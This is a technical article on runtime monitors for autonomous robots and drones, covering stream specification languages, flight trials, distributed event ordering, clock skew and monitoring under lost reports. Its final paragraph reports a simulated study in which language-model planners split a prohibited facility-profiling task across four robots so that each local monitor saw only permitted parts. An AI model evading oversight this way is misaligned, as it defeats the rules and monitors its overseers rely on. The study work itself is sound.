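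RTLola can also evaluate a stream at fixed intervals, which is necessary for checking deadlines. If a grant never arrives, no event occurs at the deadline, so a monitor that reacts only to events would not report the violation on time. To make the monitor's response time known in advance, engineers can compile the specification into a circuit on an FPGA, a chip with configurable wiring. Schirmer (2025) explains in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that the depth of the circuit then determines how long an evaluation takes, so engineers don't have to estimate a worst-case execution time for software.

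NASA's Copilot is also a stream language, but it generates C code. According to the Copilot project's website, the code runs in constant memory and constant time. Goodloe explains that Copilot monitors sample a program's variables through shared memory instead of adding instructions to the program. Engineers therefore don't have to recertify the monitored software, but the monitor may miss a brief change in a variable.

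R2U2, the NASA framework behind the takeoff rule in the first section, uses a version of LTL in which "always" and "eventually" can carry time limits:

G (takeoff_command → F[0,40] altitude ≥ 600 ft)

The monitor may take up to 40 seconds to reach a verdict on a takeoff, because the formula refers to the future. It can decide the junction formula at the moment of entry, since that formula refers to the past. Past-time rules are therefore better for a monitor that has to block an action. R2U2 also feeds its verdicts into a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model it uses to assess the system's health. Besides the electric aircraft, engineers have applied R2U2 to Robonaut2, a humanoid robot, and to NASA's Lunar Gateway.

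### Trials on aircraft

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues tested monitors for superARTIS, a helicopter of the German Aerospace Center (*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, 2020). They replayed recorded sensor data at the original rate on a computer identical to the one on board. In the data from a reconnaissance flight, the monitor detected all twelve crossings of the geofence, the virtual boundary of the permitted area.

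In another recording, people pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed yard, where reflected signals caused errors of up to 1.5 m/s in the GPS speed. The monitors raised 113 alarms about the GPS data alone and 36 about disagreement between GPS and the motion sensors. Many of the 113 had the same cause, so the count is a poor measure of the number of separate faults. Each monitor used less than 600 bytes of memory and at most 2.1 watts. The monitors ran on an FPGA, so they did not compete with the flight software for processor time. The setup in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) had no such hardware separation.

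Schirmer reports a live flight along ten waypoints. The drone had to stay within 10 m of its planned route and come within 5 m of each waypoint before a 30-second timer ran out. Once on the route, it stayed within 10 m until it turned for home. But it reached waypoint 4 late and never came within 5 m of waypoint 9, and a monitor that checked only the distance from the route would not have detected either failure.

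The aircraft maker Volocopter used monitors throughout development. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes three years of this work. One rule required a remote-control computer that lost contact with the main controller to switch to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds. Another monitor compared the position broadcasts of nearby aircraft with data from a second sensor, since an attacker can fake the broadcasts. The team ran its specifications on log files and in simulation, and ran some during a test flight of a cargo drone.

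The specifications stayed stable while the data formats and connections around them kept changing, so the team added a layer that translates between the two. The study does not count the faults the monitors found. It is good evidence that monitors can fit into an aircraft maker's process, but not that they made the aircraft safer.

The software company Galois also tested Copilot in flight on an unmanned NASA aircraft, where it monitored for failures of the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. Goodloe also describes a case with redundant sensors, in which the monitors exchanged readings and took a majority vote. The system could tolerate one component that sends different values to different receivers, and the team tested it by injecting faults and in flight.

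### Bugs that do not cause crashes

In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues tested five proprietary systems, all already validated in simulation or real operation, and four open-source ones. They recorded ordinary runs, changed values in the recorded messages and replayed them. They looked for crashes, as a conventional robustness test does, and also checked invariants such as speed limits, joint angles and the time between messages.

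In the paper's table, 38 of 75 bugs were found only through invariant checks. The total is approximate because the table and the text disagree about two of the systems. In System A, a platform for unmanned ground vehicles, the share was 22 of 27, or 81%. In the other eight systems together, it was 16 of 48, or a third.

System A was the only proprietary system that came with a concrete safety specification. For the others, the testers had to infer rules from documentation or normal behavior. One system is too little evidence to credit the specification for the difference in bug counts, although eleven of System A's bugs violated rules about time or state that an outsider would struggle to guess. The researchers also counted bugs differently in other systems, using diagnosed reports for the mature ones and estimates for the rest. All the figures come from tests with deliberately corrupted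 messages, so they do not predict how often a monitor would raise an alarm in normal service.

One bug, in the drone software ArduPilot, occurred without any corruption. The software kept each component of the velocity below the speed limit, but not the overall speed. For example, a robot with a limit of 1 m/s that moves at 0.8 m/s both north and east is traveling at about 1.13 m/s. In System E, a robot that assists people, the testers reported that the arm could hit the robot's own body. The developers did not fix the problem, and the collision later happened in use, damaging the tool at the end of the arm beyond repair.

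### Errors in the specification

A monitor's usefulness depends on the rule it checks. Goodloe gives the example "do not behave erratically", which any adult understands but is hard to formalize. "Maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path" is precise, but may not be what the expert meant.

The junction formula also has problems. Suppose A gets a grant at 10.0 s, enters at 11.0 s, leaves at 11.6 s and returns at 11.9 s. Both entries satisfy the formula. If one grant should cover only one entry, the monitor has to delete the grant's timestamp as soon as the robot uses the grant. More seriously, the formula would have held in the earlier accident, when A stopped for a person and B drove in from behind a rack, because both robots had fresh grants. The formula correctly expresses the written rule, but the rule does not require the junction to be empty. Renaming the entry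 event in a software update would also disable the monitor, because it would find no entries and never raise an alarm.

The numbers in a rule can also be wrong. Schirmer simulated an unmanned gyrocopter, an aircraft with a freely turning rotor, that cuts its engine when it crosses a geofence and spins down like a maple seed. It was supposed to land within a 1,200 m buffer. In a strong breeze of 12.4 m/s, some flights ended outside the buffer. The monitor had triggered as specified, but the buffer was too small for that wind.

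Engineers can look for such errors before flight. At Volocopter, Baumeister and colleagues first ran each monitor on traces that satisfied or violated the specification and examined the output. Engineers can also prove simple theorems that should hold for any correct version of the rule. For the junction, a useful theorem would be that the rule allows no entry on a trace without grants. Goodloe's team used an automatic prover to show that its aircraft-separation formula gives the same answer from either aircraft's point of view. Automatic provers could not handle the continuous mathematics in some theorems about aircraft motion, so experts proved those interactively.

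### Verifying the monitor's code

Even if a rule is correct, the software that translates it into code may introduce errors. The Copilot team began checking for such errors by generating random specifications and comparing the results of Copilot's interpreter with those of the generated C code. This revealed several bugs, as well as differences in decimal arithmetic between two compilers that both followed the standard.

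Random tests cover only a sample, so the team moved on to proofs. Copilot now attached a contract to each small C function, stating what the function must return, and generated that contract independently of the code. A tool called Frama-C then proved that each function met its contract. Another checker found a division by zero caused by a variable the team had initialized to zero.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a newer tool, CopilotVerifier. It proves that the specification and the generated C code are in bisimulation, meaning that they start in matching states and still match after every step. The work exposed bugs in Copilot, and the tool produces evidence that engineers can use in a safety argument. RTLola's compiler can annotate the Rust code it generates so that a verifier can check the code against the specification.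 *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions* (2025) presents a verified translation of MLTL, the logic that R2U2 uses, into regular expressions.

Each of these proofs connects one formal text to another and leaves gaps. The contracts Goodloe describes do not cover the limits of computer arithmetic. A separate analysis flagged every floating-point operation as a possible overflow, and the team had to add realistic bounds on speed and position by hand. The C code must also be compiled to machine code. A verified compiler exists, but it did not support many of the processors in the team's experiments.

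A proof about the monitor's code also does not cover the events the monitor receives. If a faulty sensor never reports B's entry, even a verified monitor raises no alarm. If the events come from a learned component such as a camera detector, its mistakes carry over into the verdict.

The response to an alarm must itself be proven safe. Goodloe considers this one of the most difficult problems in the field and warns that designing a provably safe response may be as hard as designing the autonomous controller itself. Several monitors may also trigger at once. If one response is to stop B and another is to move it out of the junction, each may be safe on its own, but someone still has to show that the combination is safe.

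## Checking a property that spans several machines

The junction rule depends on where all three robots are at the same moment, and no monitor can observe that directly. Reports take time to arrive, so the robots have moved by the time a monitor has every report about a given moment. Their clocks also differ, so timestamps do not always show which of two events came first. The methods below assume that every report arrives eventually. Even then, a monitor has to reconstruct the global state (the combined state of all the machines) from reports about slightly different moments.

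### Happened-before and consistent cuts

The obvious way to check such a property, asking every machine for its state and combining the answers, can give a wrong result. *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems* (Babaoğlu and Marzullo, 1993) gives an example in which three processes send each other requests and wait for responses. The monitor's enquiries reach the processes at different times, and the combined answers show each process waiting for another in a circle. Babaoğlu and Marzullo call this a ghost deadlock, because the deadlock did not exist. It appeared in the combined answers because one process reported its state before sending a request, and another reported its own state after receiving that request.

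The same thing can happen at the junction. Suppose A leaves and sends B the message "clear", and B enters after receiving it. If the monitor combines A's state just before leaving with B's state just after entering, it finds two robots in the junction.

Leslie Lamport's happened-before relation makes it possible to exclude such combinations. Event e happened before event f if both occurred on the same machine and e came first, if e is the sending of a message and f is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from e to f. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. A set of recorded events is a consistent cut if, for every event it contains, it also contains all the events that happened before it. A consistent cut that contains B's entry must also contain the receipt and sending of "clear" and A's exit, so it cannot show both robots inside.

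Machines can track this relation with vector clocks, which are lists of event counts with one entry per machine. A machine raises its own count by one at each of its events and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it first raises each count to the message's value if that is higher. Suppose A's first three events are entering, leaving and sending "clear", and B's first two are receiving "clear" and entering. B's list at its entry is (3, 2), which means that three of A's events happened before it. A cut with only one of A's events and both of B's is therefore inconsistent. In general, if V_i is the list at machine i's last event in the cut, the cut is consistent exactly when

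V_j[i] ≤ V_i[i], for every pair of machines i and j.

Happened-before covers only influences that travel by message. Babaoğlu and Marzullo give the example of a steam pipe with two sensors. One detects that the pipe has burst, and a few seconds later the other detects a drop in pressure downstream. The pressure report reaches the controller first, so the controller applies more heat. When the burst report arrives, the heat appears to have caused the burst. The pipe acted as a hidden channel between the two events. Robots have many such channels. If B enters because its camera detects A driving away, no message connects A's exit with B's entry, and only clocks can establish their order.

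### Snapshots of a running system

In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), Chandy and Lamport describe a method for recording a consistent global state without stopping the system. They compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, which requires several pictures taken at different moments.

One machine records its state and then, before sending anything else, sends a message called a marker to every machine it can send to. A machine that receives its first marker immediately records its state and sends markers in the same way. It records the channel that delivered the marker as empty. On each of its other incoming channels, it records the messages that arrive until a marker arrives there too. These messages were in transit when the snapshot was taken. The method requires each channel to deliver messages in the order sent.

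Suppose two machines pass a single token back and forth. The markers ensure that a recording always shows exactly one token. Without them, a recording could count the token twice, once on a machine and once in transit from it, or miss it altogether.

Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through the recorded state between the start and end of the recording, though it may never have done so. This is enough to check properties that stay true once they become true, such as a deadlock that nobody breaks. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the system is deadlocked when the recording ends, and if it shows none, the system was not deadlocked when the recording began.

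A snapshot is of little use for the junction. Two robots may be there together for only a second, so a snapshot can easily miss the violation. It can also show an overlap that was possible but did not occur.

### "Possibly" and "definitely"

*Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) proposes a monitor that handles temporary conditions by considering every order of events consistent with the messages, rather than choosing one order. A condition possibly held if it was true at some point in at least one of those orders, and definitely held if it was true at some point in all of them.

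For a finished stretch of operation, these terms determine the verdict on the junction rule. The verdict is "satisfied" if the condition "two robots are in the junction" did not possibly hold, "violated" if it definitely held, and "unknown" if it possibly but not definitely held.

The monitor arranges the consistent global states in a lattice, a grid with one axis per machine. Suppose A starts inside the junction and takes one step, leaving, while B starts outside and takes one step, entering. The grid has four states:

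| | B has not entered | B has entered |
|---|---|---|
| **A has not left** | only A inside | both inside |
| **A has left** | junction empty | only B inside |

Every possible order of events is a path from the top left to the bottom right. One path passes through "both inside" and the other through "junction empty", so the two robots were possibly but not definitely in the junction at the same time. If B entered after receiving A's "clear" message, the state "both inside" is inconsistent and only the safe path remains. If A instead left after receiving a message that B had sent from inside the junction, "junction empty" is inconsistent and the violation is definite.

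In larger lattices, a condition can definitely hold even though the monitor cannot determine in which state it held. The level of a state is the total number of steps the machines have taken, and every path contains exactly one state at each level. If all the states at one level satisfy the condition, every path includes a state that satisfies it.

For debugging, "possibly" is often the more useful result, because a state that could have occurred usually indicates a bug even if it did not occur in this run. But using "possibly" to trigger an emergency stop would cause false alarms.

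Cooper and Marzullo also define "currently", for conditions that are true at the time of the report. Their method requires little computation, but it makes each machine wait for the monitor before any step that could make the condition false. At the junction, A would have to stay inside until the monitor had checked whether B was there too. The wait might be acceptable for a program under test, but in a warehouse it would prolong the danger.

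### The junction with imperfect clocks

Clocks can resolve many cases that messages cannot. Suppose any two robots' clocks always differ by less than 0.5 s. Robot A enters the junction and later logs leaving it at 10.0 s. At that instant, robot B's clock reads between 9.5 and 10.5 s.

If B logs entering at 10.6 s, it entered after A left, and the rule held. If B logs entering at 9.3 s, A was still inside, and B broke the rule. If B logs entering at 10.3 s, either order is possible and the verdict is unknown. With d as B's logged entry time minus A's logged exit time:

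- d ≥ 0.5 s: satisfied
- d ≤ −0.5 s: violated
- −0.5 s < d < 0.5 s: unknown

The actual overlap can differ from the logged one by almost 0.5 s. An overlap of at least 1 s therefore always produces the verdict "violated", while a shorter one may produce "unknown".

A message between two machines can show the order of events when their clocks are too far apart to do so. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues, 2017) describes two processes that share a resource. One logs using it from time 45 to 50 and the other from 55 to 60. If their clocks can differ by more than 5, the two uses may have overlapped. But if the first process sends a message at 51 and the second receives it at 54, the uses cannot have overlapped, however far apart the clocks are. Likewise, if B received A's "clear" before entering at 10.3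 s, the rule held.

The bound on the skew can vary. In *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks*, Stoller (2000) gives each event an interval that contains its true time, and the interval can widen when synchronization gets worse. One event definitely occurred before another on a different machine if its interval ends before the other's begins. The method doesn't need vector clocks, which can be hard to add to existing software because every message has to carry one.

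The verdicts depend on the accuracy of the assumed bound. If the skew can reach 0.8 s, B may log its entry at 10.6 s when it actually entered almost 0.2 s before A left. The monitor would then wrongly report that the rule held. Assuming too large a bound makes more violations appear possible.

Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems*, calculated what happens when a monitor ignores clocks and uses only messages. In one example, a local condition becomes true for a moment about once a second on each of 50 machines, and the monitor looks for moments when all 50 conditions could have been true together. By their formula, only about 8% of its detections are compatible with the clocks if the real skew bound is 3 s, compared with 89% if it is 6 s. With skews of a few milliseconds, practically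 every detection would be a false alarm. For rare safety violations, they suggest accepting more false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

### How many states there are to check

Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu (2000) explain in *Efficient Detection of Global Properties in Distributed Systems Using Partial-Order Methods* that the lattice can contain on the order of Sᴺ global states when N machines each pass through S local states. Three robots with 20 local states each have up to 8,000 global states, and ten such robots have up to about 10 trillion. The worst case occurs when machines rarely communicate, because few messages then restrict the order of events.

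Chase and Garg (1995), in *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem*, proved that detecting an arbitrary condition across several machines is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Tekken Valapil and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no monitor can do all three of the following: give correct results for every condition, leave the system's execution undisturbed, and always finish in polynomial time. Designers therefore have to give up at least one of these. Cooper and Marzullo's "currently" method delays the machines, exact monitors can take exponentially long, and approximate ones return "unknown" more often.

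Many useful conditions are much easier to check, though. A conjunction of local conditions, such as "A is in the junction and B is in the junction", can be checked in time proportional to N²S, which is 2,000 for ten robots with 20 states each.

Vijay Garg and Brian Waldecker developed a method for checking such conjunctions without building the lattice. For each robot, the monitor lists the periods when that robot's own condition was true. It then compares the first period on each list. If robot A's period ended before robot B's began, it cannot overlap any later period of B's either, so the monitor discards it and moves to A's next one. The search ends when all the periods under comparison could have overlapped, or when a list runs out.

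The junction rule fits this pattern even though "at least two robots are inside" is not a conjunction, because the monitor can check each pair of robots separately. Three robots require three checks, and ten require 45. By contrast, a limit on the fleet's total power consumption cannot be reduced to a few pairwise checks, because many different combinations of moderate readings can exceed it.

For wider classes of conditions, Stoller and colleagues skip redundant orders of independent events. This made detection more than 700 times faster than a plain search in one example and more than 70 times faster in another. According to Stoller, the number of global states to check grows only linearly with the number of events per machine if clock errors are small compared with the time between relevant events. Synchronizing the robots' clocks more closely would therefore reduce both the computation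 and the number of unknown verdicts.

### Exact monitors based on solvers

Tekken Valapil and colleagues search with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Engineers write a formula for the violation once, before operation. During operation, the monitor adds constraints from the recorded events, such as that a message is sent before it is received and that clock skew stays within its maximum. The solver then either finds a consistent global state in which the rule fails or shows that none exists.

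If the reports and the skew bound are correct, this method reports every possible violation and no impossible ones, but it can be slow. In the tests described next, an exact monitor sometimes needed more than five minutes to check one second of drone data.

### Faster verdicts, more unknowns

In *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024), Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues developed a faster monitor for signal temporal logic rules. They measure time on an imaginary reference clock that differs from every machine's clock by less than the skew bound. With a bound of 0.5 s, A's logged exit at 10.0 s must have occurred between 9.5 and 10.5 s on that clock.

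The monitor divides the timeline at the ends of these uncertain periods. For each segment, it lists the possible sequences of values on each machine, such as "inside", "outside" or "inside, then outside". It then combines the machines' lists segment by segment to determine whether the rule could have been satisfied or violated. It does not check that the sequences chosen for different segments are consistent with each other, so it may include impossible histories, such as one in which a robot leaves twice after entering once. These extra histories can make a verdict unknown but never wrong, because the monitor also includes every history that could have occurred.

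Applied to the junction, the method loses some verdicts that an exact monitor would give:

| B logs entering at | Exact verdict | Approximate verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9 s | violated | violated |
| 9.3 s | violated | unknown |
| 10.3 s | unknown | unknown |
| 10.6 s | satisfied | unknown |
| 11.1 s | satisfied | satisfied |

B's entry, logged at 10.6 s, happened between 10.1 and 11.1 s on the reference clock, so between 10.1 and 10.5 s either robot could have moved first. The approximate monitor allows both orders. The exact monitor also applies the rule that events logged at least 0.5 s apart have a known order, which excludes an overlap.

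Bonakdarpour and colleagues tested the method on simulated drones and a simulated water system, each with one second of data sampled 20 times a second. The drone rule required only that the distance between every pair of drones be greater than zero, whereas a realistic rule would need a minimum separation. The exact monitor took 2.65 to 322 s when it finished, but it exceeded the 360 s time limit with four drones and either of the two largest clock skews. The fastest approximate version took at most 15.8 ms and was 32,000 to 658,000 times faster in the cases that the exact monitor completed.

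The water system was a simplified model of the storage tanks in a nuclear plant's emergency cooling system, and the rule required the tanks' outflow pressures to add up to more than 10. With four tanks and the largest skew, the basic approximate monitor took about 50 s, longer than the exact monitor. A special version for such sums keeps only the smallest and largest possible pressure of each tank in each segment. It took less than 10 microseconds and was up to 5.1 million times faster than the exact monitor. This shortcut does not work for the drones, because the distance between two drones can either rise or fall as one coordinate increases.

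The comparison is somewhat biased toward the approximate monitor, which was written in C++ while the exact one was written in Python. Adapting the exact method to this kind of data also made it slower than its original version.

Tests on randomly generated traces measured how much precision the method loses. In many traces, the first or last values alone settled the verdict. Among the rest, the approximate monitor returned "unknown" in 47 to 54% of cases where the exact monitor had a definite verdict, depending on which of four rules without time limits it checked. Deadlines were harder to check. For the rule that a response must follow within one time unit, the approximate monitor returned "unknown" for 69% of actual violations but only 7% of satisfactions, because it can combine response times from incompatible histories and so treat a missing response as possible. For a safety monitor,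 failing to identify violations is worse than failing to identify satisfactions.

Running the exact monitor whenever the approximate one returns "unknown" restores full precision. On the random traces, this saved an estimated 21.4% of the total time. That is far less than the individual speedups might suggest, because the inconclusive traces, about a third of the total, accounted for 79% of the exact monitor's running time.

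The method can also run during operation, but only for rules about the past. This version took less than 2 ms on average to process each new batch of data. It cannot give a verdict on the most recent stretch of data, because the next batch may contain events that belong there. With a skew bound of 0.5 s, the verdict is always at least half a second old, and a robot moving at 1 m/s can travel half a meter in that time.

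### Central and decentralised monitors

All these methods send the reports to one central monitor. This keeps the checking simple, but every relevant event has to cross the network, and the checking stops if the central computer fails.

Engineers can add copies of the monitor for reliability. But Babaoğlu and Marzullo point out that reports may reach the copies in different orders, so one copy may find a violation that another does not, and the copies may react in conflicting ways. For lasting conditions such as deadlock, all copies eventually agree. For temporary conditions, engineers can either check whether the condition "possibly" or "definitely" held, which does not depend on the order of arrival, or use a broadcast protocol that delivers all reports to every copy in the same order.

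A decentralised monitor divides the checking among the machines. In *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2012), Bauer and Falcone attach a monitor to each component. Each monitor replaces the parts of the formula it can evaluate locally with true or false, then simplifies the result. If anything remains undecided, it passes the remaining formula to another monitor.

Suppose two robots must never be in the junction together:

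G ¬(in_A ∧ in_B)

At each step, A's monitor fills in the value of in_A. If A is outside, the rule holds for that step whatever B does, so A's monitor sends nothing. If A is inside, the formula for that step reduces to ¬in_B, and A's monitor sends it to B's monitor, which looks up whether B was inside at that step and reaches a verdict. The formula must include the step number because B may have moved by the time it arrives.

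Bauer and Falcone report that their monitors generally needed fewer messages than sending everything to a central point would. Their method introduces a delay, because an open formula may have to pass through several machines. It also assumes that all components advance in steps on a common clock. On robots with clock skew, it would be uncertain which events belong to the same step, and the monitors would again have to check several possible orders of events.

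Bonakdarpour and colleagues show that a monitor placed on one of the machines can also use that machine's clock as the reference, which removes one source of uncertainty. In one set of water-system tests, this made checking 1.4 to 9.3 times faster.

### Fleets spread over a wide area

For a fleet in motion, clock skew also makes distances uncertain. Suppose two robots must stay at least 2 m apart, and the monitor compares the positions they logged at 10.0 s on their own clocks. Those two readings may be almost 0.5 s apart in real time. At a maximum speed of 1 m/s, a robot can move almost 0.5 m in between, so the monitor can be sure of the 2 m only if the logged distance is at least 2.5 m. In general, with a required distance D, a maximum speed v and a skew bound ε:

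logged distance ≥ D + v·ε.

For drones at 20 m/s, the same skew would require an extra 10 m. The position sensors' own errors come on top of this.

The number of pairs grows from 45 for ten robots to 4,950 for a hundred. But in a fleet spread over a wide area, most pairs are so far apart that this simple test is enough, and the monitor can run the computationally intensive analysis only on the few pairs that are close together.

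Other fleet rules concern how the machines are arranged. For example, every drone might need a radio connection to the base station, directly or through other drones. Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues developed a logic for such rules in *Monitoring Mobile and Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It represents the fleet as a network whose links change as the machines move. Its "reach" operator checks whether there is a path, within a given distance, from one machine to another that meets some condition. The path may only pass through machines that meet a second condition. For the radio rule, that could mean a path of at most three links to the base station through drones with enough battery power. The result can differ from drone to drone, so an alarm can show which part of the fleet has lost its connection.

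## What a monitor may conclude when reports are missing

The methods for combining reports from several machines all assumed that every report arrives eventually. A warehouse radio network cannot guarantee this. If the monitor receives nothing from robot B, either B has nothing to report or the network has lost its reports, and the monitor cannot tell which. A monitor that always assumes B has nothing to report will sometimes report that the junction rule held when two robots were in the junction, and people may act on that false report.

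A monitor can still reach some verdicts when reports are missing. Suppose each robot in the junction reports its presence once a second, for example "B in the junction at 16 s", and the robots' clocks agree closely enough to compare these reports. If A and B both report being there at 16 s, they broke the rule, whatever other reports are missing. Kekatos and colleagues call such a condition monotone-witness, meaning that a finite set of events proves it and no further event can disprove it. Reports of entries and exits do not provide this kind of proof, because if the network loses the report of A's exit, the monitor still records A as inside and raises a false alarm when B enters. Presence reports are therefore a better choice on an unreliable network, although they use more bandwidth.

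### Why the verdict must sometimes be "unknown"

In November 2026, Kekatos and colleagues proved a limit on what any monitor can do in this situation. They assume an adversary who can delay, reorder or drop reports and can jam a robot indefinitely, but cannot forge or alter a report. A dead spot in the radio coverage can have the same effect without an adversary. They consider three qualities that a monitor should have:

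- **Sound:** it never gives a false all-clear or a false alarm.
- **Decisive:** it never answers "unknown".
- **Available:** it answers by every deadline.

If a monotone-witness condition needs reports from at least two machines, no monitor can have all three.

The proof compares two executions. In one, A and B are both in the junction at 16 s and both report it, but the network loses B's report. In the other, A is in the junction and reports it, while B waits outside and has nothing to report. The monitor must give a verdict by 17 s. In both executions it has received the same report from A and nothing from B, so it must give the same verdict in both. "Unknown" is the only verdict that is never wrong, because "no violation" is a false all-clear if B was inside and "violation" is a false alarm if B was outside.

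In the earlier cases, a verdict was unknown because future events could still change it or because the clocks left the order of events uncertain. Here the events have already happened, but the monitor may not have received reports of all of them. *Failure-aware Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zalinescu, 2015) had already used a third truth value for such gaps in knowledge. The theorem shows that, under its assumptions, no algorithm can avoid using this third value.

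The theorem no longer applies if one of its assumptions fails:

- **Several machines.** Robot A can check its own speed limit on board, so no report has to cross the network.
- **Unlimited delay.** If every message arrived within 0.5 s and B had to send one every second, a longer silence would show that something was wrong.
- **A deadline.** A monitor that may wait indefinitely can postpone its verdict until the reports arrive. This is fine for an audit but useless for keeping B out of the junction.

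A monitor that always answers "unknown" is sound and available but useless. Kekatos and colleagues therefore also require a correct, definite verdict within a bounded time whenever no report is missing. To meet this requirement, the monitor must detect whether a report is missing.

### Sequence numbers and beacons

The simplest remedy is for each robot to number its reports. If the monitor has reports 7 and 9 from robot B, then B must have sent report 8. A gap in the numbers always means that a report was sent but has not arrived, though the monitor cannot tell from the gap whether the report is lost or only late.

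Carmakers already use such counters. AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024), a standard for communication between a car's control units, has the sender add one to a counter with every message. The receiver accepts a small jump as "some data lost" and reports an error only if the jump exceeds a set limit. Tolerating small gaps makes sense for a speed signal that the sender constantly updates. But a robot may pass through the junction so quickly that it reports its presence only once, so a monitor for the junction rule cannot ignore even a single gap.

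Sequence numbers reveal a loss only when a later report arrives, so no gap appears if the network loses B's last report. Each robot therefore also sends a periodic beacon with the current time and the highest number it has used. If B's beacon reads "16.5 s, highest number 8" and the monitor has only seven reports from B, one is missing. If the monitor has all eight, it can conclude that B sent no other reports up to 16.5 s. The monitor can therefore distinguish the two executions in the proof whenever the beacon arrives.

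DDS, the communication standard that most ROS 2 robots use, has a similar message called a heartbeat. According to RTI, a company that makes DDS software, a heartbeat shows that the sender still exists and which sequence numbers it has published. In an example from RTI's *Understanding the RTPS Packet Format*, the sender uses a heartbeat to announce that messages 1 to 6 are available, and the receiver either confirms it has them or reports which are missing.

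Beacons also require at least one message per robot per period, because if a robot is silent for a whole period, no sound monitor can rule out that it saw something relevant. Kekatos and colleagues show that one message is enough to account for the evidence, however many events occur.

### A clock that keeps running

If someone jams B, its beacons stop too. To notice this, the monitor needs its own clock. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on a network of simulated sensors. One rule raised an alarm if a device had been silent for 5 s. When all devices went silent, a monitor that read a shared log file never raised the alarm, because its time advanced only when a new line appeared. With an independent clock that ticked once a second, the monitor raised the alarm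 within one tick of the deadline. AUTOSAR likewise requires the receiver to check for new data on its own schedule, because a receiver that waits for the next message cannot detect a timeout.

Unlike a gap in the numbers, a timeout can be a false alarm, since a slow link can look like a jammed one. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, measured how the timeout affects false alarms and detection time in 300 simulated surveillance missions with occasional radio stalls. With a timeout of 2 s, the monitor wrongly flagged a robot as silent about 2.9 times per mission. With 5 s, false flags fell to about 0.5 per mission, and the monitor detected real jamming in about 4 s. With 10 s, there were no false flags, but detection took about 9 s. The right timeout for the junction depends on how far a robot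 can travel before the monitor reacts.

### Robots that join or leave

Some rules depend on which robots belong to the fleet. Suppose robot C must inspect aisle 3 every ten minutes, and the monitor receives nothing from C. Staff may have withdrawn C for repairs without assigning a replacement, in which case nobody inspected the aisle. Or C may have inspected it but lost contact before its report got through. Even a perfect test of whether C is reachable would not distinguish these cases, because C is unreachable in both.

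The remedy is to report joins and departures in the same numbered stream as other events. If C sends a departure record before it leaves, the monitor can conclude that nobody inspected the aisle.

Kekatos and colleagues tested three ways of handling missing reports in six simulated missions, in which four robots each had one sector to observe. In three missions a robot left, and in the other three it lost contact while still observing its sector. A monitor that treated long silence as a departure stopped expecting reports from that sector and gave 24 false all-clears. A monitor that treated every silent robot as still a member gave no false all-clears, but left 27 checks unresolved that a departure record would have settled. A monitor that used departure records decided all 24 checks in the departure missions correctly and still returned "unknown" when a robot had lost contact.

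### Verdicts about an earlier moment

One weakness remains. Between the moment B goes silent and the end of the timeout, the monitor sees no gap and no alarm, so a verdict of "no violation now" could be wrong. The solution is to date the verdict to the latest moment for which the monitor has complete evidence from every robot. If u_A is the latest time up to which it has all of A's reports, and likewise for B and C, that moment is

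τ = min(u_A, u_B, u_C).

Suppose the three times are 16.8, 16.5 and 14.0 s, the last of these for C. At 17 s, the monitor can report only that the rule held up to τ = 14.0 s. If no more beacons arrive from C, τ stays at 14.0 s, and the verdict remains correct for that period but becomes increasingly out of date. When all beacons arrive, the verdict lags the current time by at most about one beacon period plus the transmission time.

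Henry, Jéron and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties*, had used the same idea for machines with imperfect clocks. Their monitor evaluates the execution only up to the last moment for which it has the full history. They suggest numbering messages to detect losses and having quiet components send empty events, but their algorithm assumes that every message eventually arrives.

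### A verdict in two parts

Kekatos and colleagues combine these mechanisms in a verdict with two parts. One part is the violation status: violation, no violation or unknown. The other is the completeness of the evidence, which has four levels:

- **Intact:** the monitor can account for every report.
- **Degraded:** the order of some reports is in doubt.
- **Incomplete:** the sequence numbers show that a report is missing.
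- **Unavailable:** a robot has been silent for longer than the timeout.

A system-wide verdict is only as complete as the least complete stream it depends on. If any of the evidence is missing or altered, the monitor must report "unknown" instead of "no violation". A violation stands even if other reports are missing, because nobody can forge the reports that prove it.

For the junction at 16 s, this gives:

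| Evidence | Completeness | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A reports being inside, and all streams are complete | intact | no violation |
| A reports being inside, but one of B's reports is missing | incomplete | unknown |
| A reports being inside, but B has been silent past the timeout | unavailable | unknown |
| A and B both report being inside, but C has been silent past the timeout | unavailable | violation |

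Rules that limit the time between reports are an exception. If every robot must report at least once every 5 s, a longer gap on the monitor's own clock violates the rule, so the monitor can conclude that there was a violation instead of answering "unknown".

### The four-robot experiments

In their mission study, Kekatos and colleagues simulated three aircraft and one ground vehicle, each with a language model as its planner. The mission order prohibited the fleet from compiling a complete profile of a certain facility without approval. The planners divided this task among the robots, and each robot collected one of the profile's four parts. Every local monitor reported compliance because each part was permitted on its own.

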